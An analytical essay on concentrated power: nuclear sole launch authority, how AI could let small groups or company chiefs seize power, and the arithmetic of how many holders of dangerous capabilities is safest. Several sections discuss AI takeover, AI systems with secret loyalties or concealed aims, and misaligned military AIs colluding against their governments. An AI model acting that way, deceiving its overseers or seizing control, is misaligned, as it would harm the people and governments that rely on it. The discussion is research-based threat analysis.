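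### Monarchy, despotism and speed

Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, thinks no such arrangement could be good enough. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) she argues that the American constitution put two checks on war. Congress has to declare it, which makes hundreds of people argue in public, and then many citizens have to agree to fight. She reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as a way of spreading military power across the population. Nuclear weapons avoid both checks because a president can use them to kill millions of people without a debate or an army. She says that a country with nuclear weapons is a monarchy in this respect, even if it holds elections, and that the only solution is to get rid of the weapons.

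Her point about soldiers resembles Andreski's argument about military participation, and it seems right even if one rejects her unusual reading of the Second Amendment. Her case for abolishing nuclear weapons is harder to accept. If the problem is that Congress has no say, the obvious remedy is to give it one, though this would still give no say to the people abroad whom the weapons would kill.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, explains why one country would struggle to fix this alone. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection from both anarchy, where nothing restrains violence, and unrestrained rulers. Nuclear missiles make anarchy between countries intolerable, because any nuclear power can devastate another within an hour. Governments respond by preparing to fire quickly, which leaves the decision to one person, a result he calls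 nuclear despotism. He proposes that countries restrain one another, with smaller arsenals and slower procedures, so that more people have time to take part in the decision.

Defenders of sole authority reply that deterrence needs speed. If an enemy believed that a committee could not decide before its missiles landed, it might be tempted to strike first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that most scenarios don't require a decision within minutes and leave time for several people to take part. Submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate later. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina would go further and take land-based missiles off alert. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, told Knight-Boyle that in a crisis this could set off a race to put them back on alert, and that whoever won might be tempted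 to attack.

The need for speed is a fair reason to let one person order retaliation while missiles are on their way, but a poor one for letting that person start a nuclear war, because the side that strikes first usually chooses when to do it. The United States has long suggested that it might use nuclear weapons first to save an ally from defeat by conventional forces. A better argument for leaving that decision to one person is that the threat would be less convincing if Congress had to vote on it.

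### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

Most proposals accept this distinction and would not restrict retaliation. In January 2025 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would forbid spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The bill's main clauses, reprinted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, count any nuclear attack as a first strike unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies has already happened. Read literally, this definition would also seem to forbid launching on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. The bill had 26 co-sponsors in the House and 7 in the Senate but had received no hearing by early 2026, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *How to Get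 Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*.

A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would instead require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, had earlier suggested adding the attorney general. Knight-Boyle objects that unelected officials would in effect gain a veto over an elected president. The opposite worry, that they would be too weak a check, seems at least as serious, since a president can dismiss both officials and appoint others. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* notes that it is also unsettled whether Congress may limit the power at all.

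The war in Iran made the argument more urgent in 2026. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) cited President Trump's threat in April that "a whole civilization will die tonight". It called for a law requiring the president at least to consult congressional leaders before any first use, except in a declared war or when a nuclear attack is imminent. Consultation is a weak check, because a president could consult them and still launch. Kyrylenko's *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (2026) reported in November that more than 200 organisations were asking Congress to prevent a nuclear attack. Meanwhile, Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026) published testimony by Elbridge Colby, a senior official, that the Pentagon was giving the president more nuclear options.

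Governments have found it easier to agree that a machine shouldn't decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China declared in 2024 that humans must keep control over their use, although the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says it is unclear whether either country has acted on this since. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Asked about AI in nuclear command, a British minister replied that only the prime minister can authorise the use of the weapons, the UK Defence Journal reported. His answer rules out a launch by software, but it also shows that a government can keep a promise of human control while leaving the decision to one person.

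## How AI could let a few people rule without the many

A president may be able to order a nuclear strike alone, but to govern he needs soldiers, officials, and people whose earnings he can tax, and any of them can refuse. In March 1920 several thousand right-wing troops marched into Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a former provincial official, the new chancellor of Germany. The regular army wouldn't fight them, so the elected government fled. But Kapp gave up after four days in which senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike cut off much of the city's electricity, water and transport.

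The worry about AI is that it could do the work that Berliners refused to do for Kapp.

### Why rulers have needed other people's consent

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume asked why the many let the few govern them when the many are stronger. He concluded that governors "have nothing to support them but opinion", meaning people's belief that the government is useful to them or has a right to rule. He thought this was true even of tyrants, since a Roman emperor could drive his harmless subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

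Dean Ball, who runs a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, quoted Hume's remark in a 2026 post and inserted the word "popular" before "opinion". But Hume's example of the guards suggests that a ruler can survive without the good opinion of most people if he keeps the good opinion of those with weapons.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studies how soldiers choose sides in a coup, drawing on coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and interviews with people who took part in coups in Ghana. He argues that most soldiers want to avoid shooting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. In his view, strength or popularity therefore rarely decides the outcome. Plotters succeed if they can convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they often try to take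 over the radio station.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 fits this account. The plotters ran the army, the police and the KGB, so they had far more force than anyone else. But their nominal leader's hands shook at a televised press conference, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Some units hesitated, others changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days.

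If Singh is right, soldiers' ability to refuse is weaker protection than it sounds, because soldiers who dislike a coup may still join it once they expect it to succeed. But it still makes plotting dangerous, because a plotter has to recruit people who might report him and then hope that thousands of strangers expect the coup to succeed. He would have neither problem with machines that simply obeyed him.

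### What AI would have to replace

Ball argues that power has always depended on labour. Soldiers and police supply the force, a large bureaucracy runs the state, and taxes on people's work pay for both. A small group would need substitutes for all three to rule without the many.

Money may be the easiest thing for a government to get without its people. If datacentres produced most of a country's wealth, the government could fund itself by taxing or owning them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people's interests largely because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and it would have less reason if it could fund itself from the profits of AI.

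AI would replace officials next. It could process payments, write regulations, answer letters and carry out decisions that a human official might delay or leak. It could also read everybody's messages in search of opponents, which no police force has ever had enough staff to do. "AI-Enabled Coups" (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought) suggests that this might be enough for a head of state to take over gradually, even if the army remained human.

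Replacing soldiers and police would matter most because, as Hume noted, even an emperor had to persuade the men who enforced his rule. It would also be harder, since it requires drones and robots that can patrol streets, search buildings and confront crowds without human help.

The obvious objection is that the machinery needs people to maintain it. Datacentres need electricians, robots need spare parts, and chips come from factories that depend on suppliers in many countries. A general strike could stop an automated government as it stopped Kapp. Forethought accepts that the danger depends on AI much more capable than any that existed when its paper appeared in 2025, including robots that can do manual work. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production, though such robots still can't do most human jobs.

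This objection is strong against the idea that a small group could soon do without everyone else permanently, but weaker against the idea that it could seize power. A new ruler doesn't have to replace the electricians immediately. If he has enough machines that obey him to guard the power stations and arrest the leaders of a strike, he may be able to frighten the electricians into working. The general strike beat Kapp partly because his few thousand men couldn't be everywhere.

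The ruler's own allies would be the last people AI replaced. Dictators have always had to share the spoils with generals and party bosses, who sometimes overthrow them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a coup leader who began with human supporters could later replace even the closest of them with AI.

The change might also come without a coup. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a future United States in which elections continue and voters choose whichever candidate offers the nicest material benefits. People accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and investments, and shape what everybody reads and believes. Ball similarly says that people can lose power even while they keep voting. This version is harder to recognise than a coup because nobody breaks the law on any particular day, and some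 of it would look much like ordinary lobbying.

### Whether rulers would harm people they don't need

The best-known statement of the worst possibility was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured many others with homemade bombs. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a long passage of it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and said he had learned who wrote it only when he turned the page. One of Kaczynski's victims was a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the argument deserved an answer.

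Kaczynski considered two futures, one where machines make all the decisions and another where people keep control of them. In the second, he wrote, ordinary people might control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. The elite would no longer need anyone else's work, so the masses would be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after people, give them wholesome hobbies and treat anyone who was dissatisfied, so that people lived like domestic animals.

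Even in Kaczynski's account, then, what happens to the masses depends on what the elite wants. A ruler has no reason to kill people just because he doesn't need them. Most societies support people who are too old or ill to work, partly out of affection and decency. If AI made an economy a hundred times larger, a ruler could keep everyone in comfort for a small fraction of its output, so even a mild preference for their survival might be enough for him to do it.

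People are protected by being able to withhold something the ruler wants, and being needed is not enough. Slave owners needed their slaves. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, workers were scarce everywhere. English peasants gradually won higher wages and their freedom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually responded by tying peasants to the land. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour gives landowners a motive for serfdom, and that politics determines whether they can impose it.

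Oil states give a rough idea of how governments behave when most of their money doesn't come from their citizens' work. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs, but very little say over who rules them. Equatorial Guinea's ruling family became extremely rich after the discovery of oil in the 1990s, while many of its people stayed poor. These rulers still need human soldiers and police, so the comparison probably understates how freely an automated government could act.

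It seems that AI would remove one of rulers' reasons for treating people well and one of the people's main ways of resisting, without giving rulers any new reason to hurt them. Even so, everyone would depend on the character of the ruler and of his successor. If catastrophe includes the loss of every realistic means of removing a government, then rule by the kindly elite Kaczynski imagined would also be a catastrophe.

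### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make coups easier. The first is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. They expect pressure to make AI follow the law, so they don't assume that companies would build such a workforce by default, but they describe how that pressure could fail. In one scenario, the army of a country close to war hurriedly buys robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict, so some of them will carry out an illegal order.

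The scenario is plausible because it doesn't require anyone to plan a coup. A head of state may simply want an army that obeys him, and the danger appears only when he or a successor gives the wrong order. But automation could also make coups harder. If Singh is right that soldiers back whoever seems to be winning, a plotter can sometimes bluff a human army into joining him. Machines that reliably obeyed only lawful orders would do so whoever seemed to be winning, so seizing the radio station would gain him nothing. Whether automation makes coups easier or harder therefore depends largely on whose orders the machines treat as final.

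AI companies may be the first institutions where staff lose the power to refuse. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees were defending their boss that time, but they could have used the same threat against him. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. As AI becomes able to do more of this work, a mass resignation would hurt the company less.

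The second mechanism is secret loyalties, which a system would hide until they mattered. They are harder to oppose than open loyalty because people can't object to an arrangement they don't know about. A single compromised system could also be copied into many institutions that believe they are using a neutral tool. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to create such a system. Researchers have shown in experiments that a model can conceal an aim until particular conditions arise, but that is a long way from a system that could deceive a suspicious army's inspectors.

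The third mechanism is exclusive access to AI with dangerous skills, such as designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion. The head of an AI company might restrict the newest model to himself and a few colleagues, perhaps for legitimate security reasons, and gain an advantage nobody else could match. Forethought calculates that if AI became as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could afford to run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies. Since the copies could run day and night, they could do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. That level of efficiency by 2030 is a big assumption, but even a thousandth of that workforce would be several times larger than any government's armed forces.

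### Whether rival companies would be enough

No company currently has anything like this advantage. Cotra (2026) observed in June, in *Could a company overpower nations?*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. If one of them tried to misuse its best model, the others would have models nearly as good, and so would the governments that bought from them.

A lead of a few months might matter much more if AI began to speed up AI research. Chan and colleagues, who include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, explain how better AI systems could do more research and so produce still better systems. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Economists summarise the balance with a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same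 speed if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those figures held and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. At that speed, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

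But several things could slow or prevent this. Researchers have to test their ideas on expensive chips, and the limited data suggest there would be no such explosion if these experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether they must. Even if an AI system designed a better drone in an afternoon, someone would still have to obtain the motors and batteries, build a factory and test the result. Chan and colleagues add that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give other people time to respond, and that rivals might acquire the same capabilities.

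Forethought replies that plotters might not need factories if they could take control of weapons an army already had. They might not need many weapons either, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. This is a good reply if armies come to rely on autonomous weapons. Until they do, the need to make and move physical things remains a serious obstacle for any company that wants to overthrow a government.

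Rivalry between companies also does little to stop a head of state who can persuade or compel one of them to build an army that obeys him, even if two others make equally good models. Forethought therefore thinks the risk would be significantly higher with only one leading project but still serious with several.

### Heads of government and company chiefs

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a writer who appears on the forum LessWrong as nonplus (2026), tries to estimate how likely these possibilities are. The essay, which ran in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, arrives this century. It also assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Given both assumptions, it puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end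 up controlling the future at about 23%.

Most of that risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. This would not require a coup at home, because a small group already runs the country. The Chinese Communist Party's Politburo, for example, had 24 members when the party appointed it in 2022. In the other route, the elected head of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. The company would supply the technology, and the politician would supply legal authority over the army and police.

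Routes through a company leader come to only about 8%. The author's main reason is that a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. This is a good reason. Datacentres are enormous and use a great deal of electricity, so officials know where they are and can cut off the power. Police can also arrest executives, and courts can freeze bank accounts. A company allied with the president wouldn't face this opposition, which suggests that the 8% is mostly about company leaders acting against their government.

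The argument holds only if officials notice in time, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders being able to see it. The government must also still be able to act without the company's help. Cotra expects countries to rely increasingly on AI for protection against other people's AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. A government that depended on one company to defend its computer networks and run its weapons would find it much harder to send in the police against that company.

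Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also worry about company chiefs. *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group well known, has two endings, and a chief executive takes over in neither. In one, AI systems escape everybody's control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI in time, and the chief executive is only one of several people on the committee that oversees it. But in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), the group calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could in effect become dictator of the world. That is compatible with a probability of 8%, which is high for such an event. The group also considers the committee in its happier ending an undesirable concentration of power, and such a committee could easily have fewer than 25 members.

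The figures in *Paths to extreme power concentration* look more exact than they are. nonplus says that the ranges are wide and that the estimates combine gut feelings with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. A model like this usually splits a route into steps, assigns each a probability and multiplies them. If a route has four steps and someone gives each a 60% chance, the total is 13%. Someone slightly more pessimistic who gives each step 70% gets 24%. Nobody could defend choosing one of those inputs over the other, yet the choice nearly doubles the answer. The exercise is still useful because it shows which step a critic disputes. The ranking of the routes also seems more trustworthy than the totals, since it rests on the observation that governments, unlike companies, have armies.

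### If the AI has aims of its own

The 23% applies only to futures in which researchers solve alignment. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes for better odds but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). If he is anywhere near right, the 23% leaves out many possible futures.

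Forethought agrees that a group might seize power with AI systems that only appeared loyal, and that the systems might later take power for themselves. Even if the coup leader didn't rule for long, his coup would matter because it would probably make the AI takeover easier. To take power, an AI system has to gain control of weapons and avoid the people who could switch it off. A successful coup leader would already have given it the weapons and dismissed many of those people, and he would have strong reasons to ignore anyone who warned him that his AI was untrustworthy.

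Cotra describes a related danger. If the AI systems that ran the American and Chinese armed forces were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against the two governments, even if they had different goals. Dividing military power between two countries would then offer much less protection than it seems to, because the two sides' AI systems wouldn't necessarily oppose each other.

The fear that an AI would take power for itself might deter some plotters from using it to stage a coup. It wouldn't deter someone who was convinced that his own systems were loyal, and the systems best at deceiving him would be the ones that convinced him. Progress on alignment makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also gives would-be dictators more reliable AI, unless developers design it to refuse to help with a coup.

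### What 272 experts estimated

The broadest survey of opinion, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Each expert judged the risks in their own field by dividing 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to late 2030.

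On average, the experts gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no additional measures against AI risks, and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones. The risk's average severity rating was 3.47 out of 5, just below the 3.49 of the three highest-rated risks. When the researchers asked the whole panel to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

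It is tempting to treat the 18% as confirmation of the 23% from *Paths to extreme power concentration*, but the two describe very different events:

| Source | Event | Assumptions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved | About 23% |
| nonplus | The same, through a company leader | The same | About 8% |
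| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation by late 2030 | No additional measures against AI risks | 18% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | The same | Practical, cost-effective measures | 11% |
| Christiano and Wiblin | AI systems take over, leaving no human in charge | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |

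The survey's definition of catastrophe is much looser. A harm qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. A cartel of AI companies that overcharged its customers by more than $100 billion would qualify without seizing power. The category also covers rising inequality.

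The survey's researchers acknowledge part of this problem. Their scale puts a permanent authoritarian regime in the same category as one million deaths, but they say it may belong with 100 million. They also warn that the percentages are summaries of expert opinion, not measured frequencies. The range they report around the 18%, from 12.1% to 24.8%, shows how much the panel's average might have changed with a different sample of experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

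Forecasting tournaments that used a stricter definition of catastrophe, including one that required 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. These estimates don't measure the chance of a coup either, since a small group could take permanent control of a country or the world while killing very few people.

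## Few holders or many: the arithmetic of access

If a coup is easier when only a few people have the best AI, one remedy is to let more people have it. The best-known argument against doing so is Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once drawn, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

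Bostrom's main example begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard couldn't have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have closed every physics department, but then clever students would have wondered why. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom, or out of curiosity.

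The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, which is roughly the world's condition now, states can't watch people closely enough to stop practically every individual or small group from doing what almost everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

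Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Xia and colleagues estimate that famine would kill at least that many people after the largest war they modelled between India and Pakistan, but not after the smallest.

He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He doesn't say that civilisation is doomed, since the world could leave the semi-anarchic condition, but the ways he describes of doing so involve far more policing and global government than exist now.

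### Easy nukes and safe first strikes

Bostrom calls the glass-and-battery bomb a Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes", meaning that small groups can cause mass destruction so easily that the apocalyptic residual is very likely to devastate civilisation. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage each attack does. Hundreds of groups would have to succeed with a small nuclear bomb, but one group would be enough with a germ that killed billions from a single release. Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people could build one such bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If they could make the germ in that time instead, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

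Reducing the number of people who want to kill is therefore less useful than one might hope. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive the next such weapon would be, and he treats it as roughly equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastating civilisation could then take anywhere from one attacker to more than a thousand. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if there were enough of them before and too few after.

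A Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", involves powerful actors, usually states. Missile submarines discourage such a strike today, because they would survive to retaliate. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. A state might then escape almost unharmed if it struck first, but be destroyed if it waited. In that position, a leader who was neither mad nor cruel could attack because he feared the other leader was reasoning the same way.

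The vulnerable world hypothesis supports keeping dangerous technology in few hands only in the case of easy nukes. In the case of a safe first strike, the people who would launch it already have the weapons. Bostrom remarks that a handful of actors able to strike first would not be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to, so the danger comes from incentives that would lead an ordinary person to strike.

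### What small chances add up to

The effect of adding holders is a matter of simple probability. Suppose there are N holders, each with a chance p of using the capability in a given year, and that their decisions are independent. Each has a chance of 1 − p of not using it. The chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

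If p is one in a million, the annual risk is 0.1% with 1,000 holders and 63% with a million. (It isn't 100% because some years would have two or three attackers and others none.) While the risk is small, it is nearly N times p, so doubling the number of holders doubles it. The risk also accumulates over time, so 1,000 holders have about a 9.5% chance of causing a disaster within a century.

A small number of holders is safe only if p is small for them too. Two rival leaders, each with a 5% chance of striking first in a given year, would together pose an annual risk of almost 10%, about a hundred times the risk from the 1,000 holders.

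Nobody has measured p for any group, and even the nuclear record is weak evidence about it. The nuclear powers have held their weapons for roughly 500 country-years since Nagasaki without using them in war. If each country had had a 0.6% chance of using them every year, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance that none would be used. So we can't tell from the record whether p is one in a million or thousands of times larger.

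### How long a civilisation would last

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos, a doctor with the California National Guard, uses the same arithmetic to examine whether civilisations might destroy themselves soon after they master biology. That could explain why nobody has heard from any others. He uses E for the number of people or organisations able to end a civilisation and P for the yearly chance that each of them will. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median lifetime is about 0.7/(EP) years.

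To estimate how large E might become, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The 585,000 articles listed about 1.56 million different author names, almost 180,000 of which appeared on five or more articles. These people might be able to use a genetic method for making a civilisation-ending germ if somebody discovered one. Sotos concludes that the median survival time would be decades to centuries, even with optimistic values of P. With 180,000 holders, his formula gives about 39 years if P is one in ten million, and about 390 years if it is one in a hundred million.

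He also suggests planning around a much lower risk than the 50% that defines the median lifetime. With 10,000 holders and a P of one in ten million, the median lifetime is about 700 years, but the risk reaches 1% after ten years.

The model makes strong assumptions. All holders have the same P, P never changes, and the holders act independently. The weapon always works, and its first use ends civilisation, by which Sotos means that the civilisation can no longer communicate across space. E counts only those who could both make the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, although the design of nuclear weapons is fairly well known.

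By that definition, someone who has written five papers on genetic techniques isn't a holder. Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms than his count of authors suggests. His range of decades to centuries therefore depends on a discovery that nobody has made and that ordinary specialists could use. The model is more useful for showing how well people would have to behave if that happened. Sotos imagines hospitals around the world employing a million people to write custom viruses for treating cancer. If each of them could end civilisation, keeping the risk below 1% over ten years would require a P of less than one in a billion, which he doubts human nature allows.

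In an earlier model by Joshua Cooper, which Sotos describes, each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. Humanity lasts 8,000 years on average, which looks much more reassuring, but Cooper counted humanity as extinct only when fewer than 4,000 people were left. Those odds would produce about a thousand attacks in the first year, so for most of the 8,000 years the population is presumably too small to produce many attackers.

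### Mistakes by well-meaning people

The same formula applies to people who mean no harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations where any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Each wants what is best for all but makes an imperfect estimate of whether the step would do good.

Suppose several laboratories could each release a mosquito with an altered gene that spreads through the wild population, and that the release would be harmful. Each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and going ahead. With one laboratory, the chance of a release is 10%. With five it is 41%, and with ten it is 65%. The risk rises even though each laboratory is as careful as before, because the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Similarly, the winner of an auction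 tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, people's errors in judging a step follow a bell curve, and the step is harmful by one standard deviation, the usual measure of their spread. One person acting alone would go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Their historical cases include the wild rabbits of Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few would do little harm and would give him something to hunt. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

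The reverse problem arises when any member of a group can block a step. The most pessimistic member then decides, and good ideas are rejected too often. A rule that several people must all agree before anyone launches a missile or releases an AI model has this drawback, but accepting it is sensible if wrongly going ahead would be far worse than wrongly holding back.

The people involved can reduce the curse by holding a majority vote and respecting the result, or by demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the curse doesn't affect everyone who can act alone, because a rational person would notice that others had the same opportunity and held back, and would treat that as a warning. This is right in principle, but the person needs some idea of how many others there are, and a laboratory working in secret may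 not know.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue for unilateral action. The argument seems fairly strong for leaks and unpopular theories, where a mistake usually does limited damage. It is weak for a contagious organism, which nobody can recall after release, and the historical record could not include a maverick whose mistake killed everyone.

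### Adding the danger of domination

So far the arithmetic favours as few holders as possible, because it leaves out what a sole holder could do to everyone else. Rivals make it harder for a regime to rule forever. In a post for Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if it produces successors who still believe in it, and that while freer countries exist, it must either expose those successors to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. He therefore considered movement towards world government the great political danger. Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure, since a bad regime that captured it might never permit an alternative.

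A simple formula can put both dangers together. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a published model, and its numbers are invented. As before, each of N holders has a yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that the chance of one holder permanently dominating everybody else is c/N. It is c a year if there is a single holder, half that if there are two, and so on. When the risks are small, the total is roughly:

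pN + c/N

When there are N holders, adding one more raises the risk of misuse by p and lowers the risk of domination by about c/N². The total risk is lowest when these two changes are equal in size, at N = √(c/p), where it equals 2√(cp).

Let c be 0.05, so that a sole holder has a 5% chance each year of taking over for good. If p is one in a million, the best number of holders is about 224 and the total risk is 0.045% a year. If p is one in ten thousand, the best number is about 22 and the risk is 0.45%. The table shows other cases, using the exact formula for misuse.

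| Number of holders | Yearly risk if p is one in a million | Yearly risk if p is one in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 9 | 0.56% | 0.65% |
| 22 | 0.23% | 0.45% |
| 224 | 0.045% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% |

On these numbers, both one holder and ten thousand are much riskier than a number in between. Having twice or half as many holders as the ideal raises the risk by only a quarter, so the exact number isn't critical. But nobody knows p to within a factor of a hundred, and that much uncertainty changes the ideal number tenfold.

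Even with the best number of holders, the risk may be too high, because 0.45% a year adds up to about 36% over a century. A society can then reduce the risk further only by changing p or c, for example with better defences or stronger checks on each holder. A fourfold reduction in either would halve the minimum risk. The formula assumes that somebody must have the capability, although the safest number of holders for some weapons is zero.

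The answer depends heavily on what the capability can do. A plague is of little use to a would-be ruler or to anyone resisting him, so c is close to zero and the formula implies that there should be as few holders as possible. For AI that can run an army, c may be large, and a rival with similar AI might be able to resist. One frontier model may have both kinds of ability, so a single answer for the whole model is hard to defend.

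### Where the formula goes wrong

Holders are rarely equal. Suppose there are 224, but one has 90% of the computing power and the others share the rest. By a standard measure of market concentration, this is equivalent to having about 1.2 equal holders, which would put the risk of domination at about 4% a year instead of 0.02%. If the 223 small holders can each still cause a catastrophe, the world has the misuse risk of wide access and most of the domination risk of monopoly. Giving many people a little access therefore restrains the largest holder only if it lets them resist that holder.

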